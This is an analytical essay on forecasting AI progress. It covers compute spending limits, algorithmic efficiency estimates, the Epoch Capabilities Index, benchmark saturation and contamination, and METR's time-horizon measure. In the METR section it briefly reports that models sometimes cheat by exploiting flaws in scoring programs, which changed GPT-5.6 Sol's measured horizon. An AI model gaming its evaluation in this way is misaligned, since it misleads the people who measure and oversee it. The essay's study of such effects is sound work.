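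One analyst expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The companies would have to cover the difference from reserves or raise it from lenders or shareholders, who could become unwilling to provide it.

For a few years, AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. At the end of 2025, the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while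 the world's supply tripled, Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

After that, they can grow only as fast as the world produces chips. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The investment required is a better reason to expect a slowdown than any single shortage, because it would still be a limit if companies solved their problems with power and memory.

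### The same result for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute is needed to reach a given level of performance, and it improves when researchers find better methods or data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the same range. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. This equals a 2.7-fold gain each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3).

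The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each score on a composite index, MIRI found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute and drew a line through them. The median slope implied a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average implied 60-fold. The post's final estimate for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

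The figures differ partly because MIRI's includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues largely left out. MIRI also measured catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model. Developers can catch up with little compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, but this doesn't help anyone build the world's best model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. At the frontier, however, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

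The data are also poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found gains from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but called this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI also guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The lower estimates are safer for forecasts about the best models.

Growth in compute may have produced much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a reduction of more than 20,000 times. As developers scale up, the growing benefit of one old invention can therefore look like years of steady discovery. But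 the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five powers of ten.

The table shows how the two kinds of growth combine over two years. The growth of compute already includes better hardware, so adding hardware separately would count it twice.

| Case | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, low efficiency estimate | 5× | 3× | 225× |
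| Recent growth, Epoch AI's guess | 5× | 10× | 2,500× |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5× | 3× | 20× |
| Spending stops growing and efficiency gains slow | 1.5× | 1.5× | 5× |

In the top row, compute grows 25-fold and efficiency 9-fold, so the model performs as if its developer had used 25 × 9 = 225 times the compute with the old methods. On Hoffmann's formula, this cuts the reducible error by a little more than half, but it does not make the model 225 times as capable. The efficiency figure in the bottom row is invented to show what could happen if better methods depend on growing compute.

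### If the inputs slow down

80,000 Hours argues that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI will reach AGI by about then or progress will slow significantly. If so, the chance of AGI in any one year is highest while these inputs are growing quickly.

If AGI requires some unknown amount of effective compute, and every tenfold increase has a 10% chance of reaching it (an invented figure), then 15-fold growth a year, as in the top row of the table, gives a yearly chance of about 12%. That chance falls to about 7% if spending stops growing, and to about 4% if efficiency gains slow as well. AGI could still arrive after the slowdown, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is simplifying when it presents two outcomes, AGI by 2030 or slower progress. The argument also assumes that more effective compute would eventually be enough to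 reach AGI.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while funding rises, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding stops rising. At the slower rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase the post projects for 2022 to 2028. One reader of the post estimated 1.56-fold growth instead, because chip production would keep expanding. Another expected progress to lag behind compute, so that a slowdown in 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

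Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He cites the steep increase in resources needed to halve the error, and also gains that developers can make only once. One such gain came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base. That growth may be over, since 80,000 Hours says reinforcement learning now accounts for the majority of training compute. Ord expected some gains still to come in 2026, so this year's fast progress is only weak evidence against his forecast, and the next two years will test it better.

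One reply is that efficiency would keep improving even if investment stayed at a constant share of the economy. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* combines a threefold efficiency gain a year with 1.4-fold better hardware a year and gets a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years. This is a good answer to predictions of a standstill, but it assumes that efficiency gains would continue without the growth in compute that may have produced many of them.

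Other critics answer that better models earn more money, which pays for the next round of scaling. In the discussion with Ord, a reader cited OpenAI's claim that the value of its models rises with their cost. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that a $10 billion training run is small beside the annual revenue of leading AI products. So far, investors have funded growth well beyond what analysts predicted. Revenue can sustain the expansion for several more years, but it can't shorten the time needed to build a chip factory, and it would have to grow enormously to support trillions of dollars of investment a year.

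The reply that could matter most is that AI will take over much of the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could keep speeding up progress even on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which they could not, because better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as the available compute allows. The paper adds that automated researchers limited to a fixed stock might develop methods suited to small training runs, which human researchers have had less reason to look for while compute was growing fivefold a year.

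## Benchmark scores and the speed of progress

Forecasters mostly use benchmarks to measure what models can do. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so hardly any test gives a useful score for both GPT-4 and a model from late 2026.

### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by linking tests through models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the method, which resembles how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Suppose an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test. The middling model's results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to estimate how far apart the old and new models are.

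Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(*C* − *D*)])

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A program estimates all three together using only the scores, not release dates or compute. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, on which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, have the same difficulty (145.4) but very different slopes.

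| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. A model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150, and a model's usefulness may not rise in proportion to its score. No value on the scale marks human level. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both.

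Small differences in score mean little. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a new record, 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide. The scores of old models also change when Epoch AI adds new data and fits the index again. Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 in one published table and 153.1 in another.

The index currently uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It takes each model's best score on each benchmark at any setting, including those that use the most computation per answer. Some of the rise in the index may therefore come from using more computation per answer, and the index does not separate this from other gains. An average can also hide uneven performance across subjects. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, the highest score at the time,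 and notes that the model led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

### The change of pace in 2024

| Record holder | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123–129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |
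| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis finds a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The newest scores are close to that trend, with the record rising 16 points in just under thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led by mid-November, but Epoch AI had changed its statistical method on 4 November, so scores published since then are not strictly comparable with the earlier score of 166.

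A simple way to test for a break in a trend is to fit two straight lines that meet at some date, try every date, and keep the one that fits best. But two lines can always match past data at least as well as one, so a closer fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a cut-off date, predicted scores for the following six months, added one more model, and repeated the process. It then left out individual data points to see whether the same kind of curve still predicted best.

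This test covered four measures of ability, and progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, the length of tasks that models complete, and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well. The data therefore support a change of pace but cannot show whether it happened once or is still going on, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

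Some of the apparent speed-up could be an artefact. If a laboratory withholds a better model for a year, the record score stays flat and then jumps, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked this by drawing straight lines between releases, and its conclusion held. The choice of break date is a bigger problem. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, on Anthropic's internal version of the index, progress sped up 1.86-fold with the break at one model and 4.28-fold with the break at the next.

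The April 2024 break also depends heavily on GPT-4, which held the record for almost a year. In the thirteen months before the break, the best score rose by only 1.4 points. But the interval around GPT-4's score is nine points wide, and if the true score is near the bottom of it, progress never stalled and the later speed-up was smaller than it appears. Reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up, since they arrived five months after the break. The best score among models without reasoning training rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, much faster than in the year before.

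The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed a speed-up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

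### How long three hard tests lasted

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, consists of puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces them with small interactive environments whose rules the player must discover by acting. People can solve all of these environments.

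| Test | Date | Score | Model and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | Best model, original 50 problems |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | 17.6% | GPT-5.1 |
| | November 2025 | 31.1% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| | December 2025 | 52.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
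| | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up |
| | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features |

The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch. The two scores are for different sets of problems because Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the original Tier 4 and published a corrected version in June 2026. A perfect mathematician could have scored only about 60% on the old set, so the early 5% is equivalent to about 8%, and the correction explains very little of the rise.

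OpenAI's ARC-AGI-2 score tripled in the four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. By late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the end of the year was close to the maximum.

Tests can have such short lifetimes even if progress doesn't accelerate. At a steady 14 index points a year, the best models take eleven months to gain the 13 points that separate a score of 20% from 80% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI. On a test with WeirdML's slope, going from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years. Steady progress on the index can therefore take a steep test from nearly impossible to nearly useless within a year or two, and observers who watch only that test will tend to see a sudden leap.

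### The set-up around the model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both scores date from the day OpenAI launched the model. They differ because of the harness, the software that presents each situation to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it can recall of earlier ones. The standard harness treats every company's models alike. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* also notes that features such as persistent memory can change a result.

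Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 32.5 points by which GPT-6 Astra's standard score beat the July record. The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%, because comparing 99.9% with the July score would count better software as a better model. Companies do sell models together with such software, though, so 99.9% is more relevant for judging what a complete system can do. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation says it is not claiming that the model is AGI.

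### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model must write a fix for each bug, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

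The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%. GPT-5.2 had already reached 80% in December 2025, so most of the apparent room for improvement was not real. Scores could stop rising at 84% even if models kept improving, and a model could exceed 84% by remembering what a faulty test expects. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, which models often failed, so it can't be extended to the other 362.

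Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while leaked answers make them look better. Epoch AI rescales scores when it knows a test's error rate, as it did for FrontierMath, but a similar correction for leaks would require knowing what each developer trained on. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "flawed" in September 2026 but still includes it in its index. One flawed test out of 59 has a limited effect on the index. Training models to do well on tests in general would distort it more, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of this among models whose parameters anyone can download.

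### Results on open mathematical problems

A model cannot have seen the answer to an unsolved problem in its training data. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a family of geometric objects. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra also lists two results on the gaps between prime numbers.

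How much to trust these claims depends on who or what has checked them. Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies every logical step. Readers of those still need to know whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and whether the result is new and important. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without such a proof could contain errors, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result should count as a company's claim until outside specialists have checked it. The equations are the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem, and the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before deciding.

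The zeta and Hodge results also relate to Millennium Prize Problems but don't solve them. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line, and proving that some region beside the line contains none is a much weaker result. The Hodge proof covers only one family of objects, not the full conjecture.

If most of the results hold, they show that models can solve problems when nobody knows which method will work, or whether any will, and can produce a whole argument that other mathematicians can use. FrontierMath cannot show this, because its problems already have known answers and were chosen so that those answers are easy to mark. A forecaster who attributed high test scores to memorised material would need another explanation for these results.

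But a list of successes doesn't include the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath means it solved 42 of 43 problems, whereas 722 manuscripts would be far more impressive from a thousand attempts than from a million. The count also doesn't measure how many of the results mathematicians will care about. Mathematicians do seem to find the tools useful, since 25% of new preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An acknowledgement may refer to a key idea or to help with the wording.

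### From saturated tests to dates

The argument for short timelines begins with the record above. Specialists have repeatedly built tests they expected to stay hard, and models have mastered them within a year or two. The index has risen steadily for two years and shows no sign of levelling off. If the tests measure abilities that research and office work require, a few more years at this pace should produce systems that can do most of that work. Forecasting AI Futures goes further and gives roughly even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028. It bases this partly on a jump in Anthropic's scores in early 2026, though it considers the jump a probable outlier.

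The argument is weak where it infers ability at work from test scores. A benchmark question states what the solver has to do, contains or points to the information needed, and has an answer that someone can mark quickly. Much paid work has none of these features. Reinforcement learning also works better on tasks with checkable answers, so laboratories improve their models fastest on the tasks that are easiest to use as tests. The index could therefore rise for years while abilities that are hard to mark lag behind.

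Newer tests of open-ended work offer considerable support for this. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions. The Remote Labor Index, which appeared around the same time, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. When the index was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On another set of 91 office tasks, reported by The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. The strongest models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources.

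In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave well-resourced agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both submissions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls its findings tentative and plans a larger sample. It expects training on checkable tasks to speed up progress on narrow problems but not to cause an explosion in AI research. Two cases can't establish that, but they show that agents can do good engineering without producing good research.

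Epoch AI's Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham ran a similar test on their own organisation's work in October 2026. Models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 6.2 points on an internal test of longer projects. The same day, Epoch AI published results for six models on its real work tasks. None of the six, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

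Defenders of short timelines can answer that these scores are low but rising. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 raised the best result on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8% within about eight months of the test's release. Part of that gain came from better software around the models. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 were also about 5% fourteen months before models saturated it, so a low score today is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

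Whether scores on freelance projects will rise as fast depends on how well laboratories can train models for that work. A program can mark a million mathematics answers overnight, but a person has to inspect every animation and floor plan in the Remote Labor Index. If models learn to judge such work reliably themselves, or if skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest, scores on open-ended tests should soon rise as steeply as the others did. If neither happens, the ECI could pass 180 by late 2027 at its present pace and still be little help in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

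## The length of tasks AI can complete

Another way to connect test results with work is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025 and calls it the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take the person two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster.

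### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours, including a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every task.

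METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience, but no prior knowledge of the projects, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no measured time.

Each model attempted each task about eight times (six in METR's current procedure), and each run counted as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

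*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ]

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on every task of that length.

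### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The table marks values that predate the correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
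| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
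| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | After |

The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee doubted that anyone could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

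### Three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR's January update gave a similar 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, 8-fold if they double every four months, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

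The two faster rates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR calculated all these rates before the March correction.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between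 GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may be an effect of the uneven scale.

The year from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview is a fairer test because it lies entirely above that stretch. Starting from o3's horizon of 121 minutes, doubling every seven months would give about 6 hours by April 2026, doubling every four months would give 15, and doubling every 89 days would give 32. Only the 6-hour figure falls outside the interval for Mythos Preview. The test isn't decisive, because the seven-month trend would predict about 11 hours if o3 were at the top of its interval. Still, four months looks like the best single estimate of the doubling time.

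The Epoch Capabilities Index leads to a similar estimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, reports that the 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five points on the index. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a month of working time, or 167 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Reaching it from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours requires 5.8 doublings. The count in the table starts at the model's announcement in April 2026.

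| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours | 80% success, from 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| 89 days | 10 months (February 2027) | 17 months (September 2027) |

The dates span two and a half years, even though every cell uses the same model and the same target. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nine months at the four-month rate and well over a year at the slowest rate. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which would shorten the 23 months to between 21 and 22.

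Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much. If the true 50% horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the four-month trend reaches a working month in September 2027. If it was 55 hours, the trend reaches a working month in October 2026.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for the same milestone was mid-2029, but they thought 2027 was likely if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. Horizons have since grown at about that faster rate.

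### Few long tasks and few human times

METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. The measured times come only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer task sets. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample of people exceedingly small and biased. If the human times were all off by the same percentage, every horizon would be too long or too short, but the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grew with task length would change the doubling time too.

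How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the project. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times. A 16-hour horizon might therefore correspond to one to three hours of work by someone who knows the code.

Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score them. An evaluator can count a cheated run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. Because there are so few long tasks, that choice can shift the upper end of the curve considerably. In June 2026 METR got three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider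 them robust.

METR has started looking for measures that still work when it runs out of long tasks. One is the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent can make an improvement for less money than people can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

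### Higher reliability

A company that lets an agent work unsupervised may need it to succeed 95% or 99% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons give a β of about 0.85. On the resulting curve, the success rate is 95% for tasks of around 30 minutes and 99% for tasks of around 4 minutes.

These two figures are only an illustration, because METR doesn't trust such readings. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the original study (every 207 and 204 days).

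### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have explicit criteria for success, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. None requires working with other people or agents. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores improved as quickly on the messier half as on the less messy half.

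This is less reassuring because none of the tasks were very messy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that their average messiness rating was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR addressed part of this criticism on 20 November 2026 with new evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluations added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The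 models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For comparison with real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter. The fit uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% values are far below the shortest task in either group.

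Naam's more careful analysis also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about 9 minutes. He calculates that horizons inferred from the newest models' index scores are 33 and 41 times longer, and argues that the gap is widening. The contractors' lack of context could explain a factor of 5 to 18, so the messiness of real work probably explains much of the rest. Naam is right that METR's horizons are weak evidence of how long an agent can work reliably inside a company. Real progress is much slower than the trend at 80% success, as he claims, but OpenAI's figures don't support that claim at 50%.

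### Whether the curve will bend

METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Most of the models in the table above came out after that period. METR has since seen no sign of a slowdown that would let it fit an S-shaped curve, but this is weak evidence against one, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

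People who expect the trend to bend upward argue that later doublings should be easier, since someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. Kwa and colleagues add that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also think AI's help with AI research would probably speed up the trend. METR has since concluded that development at Anthropic is very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

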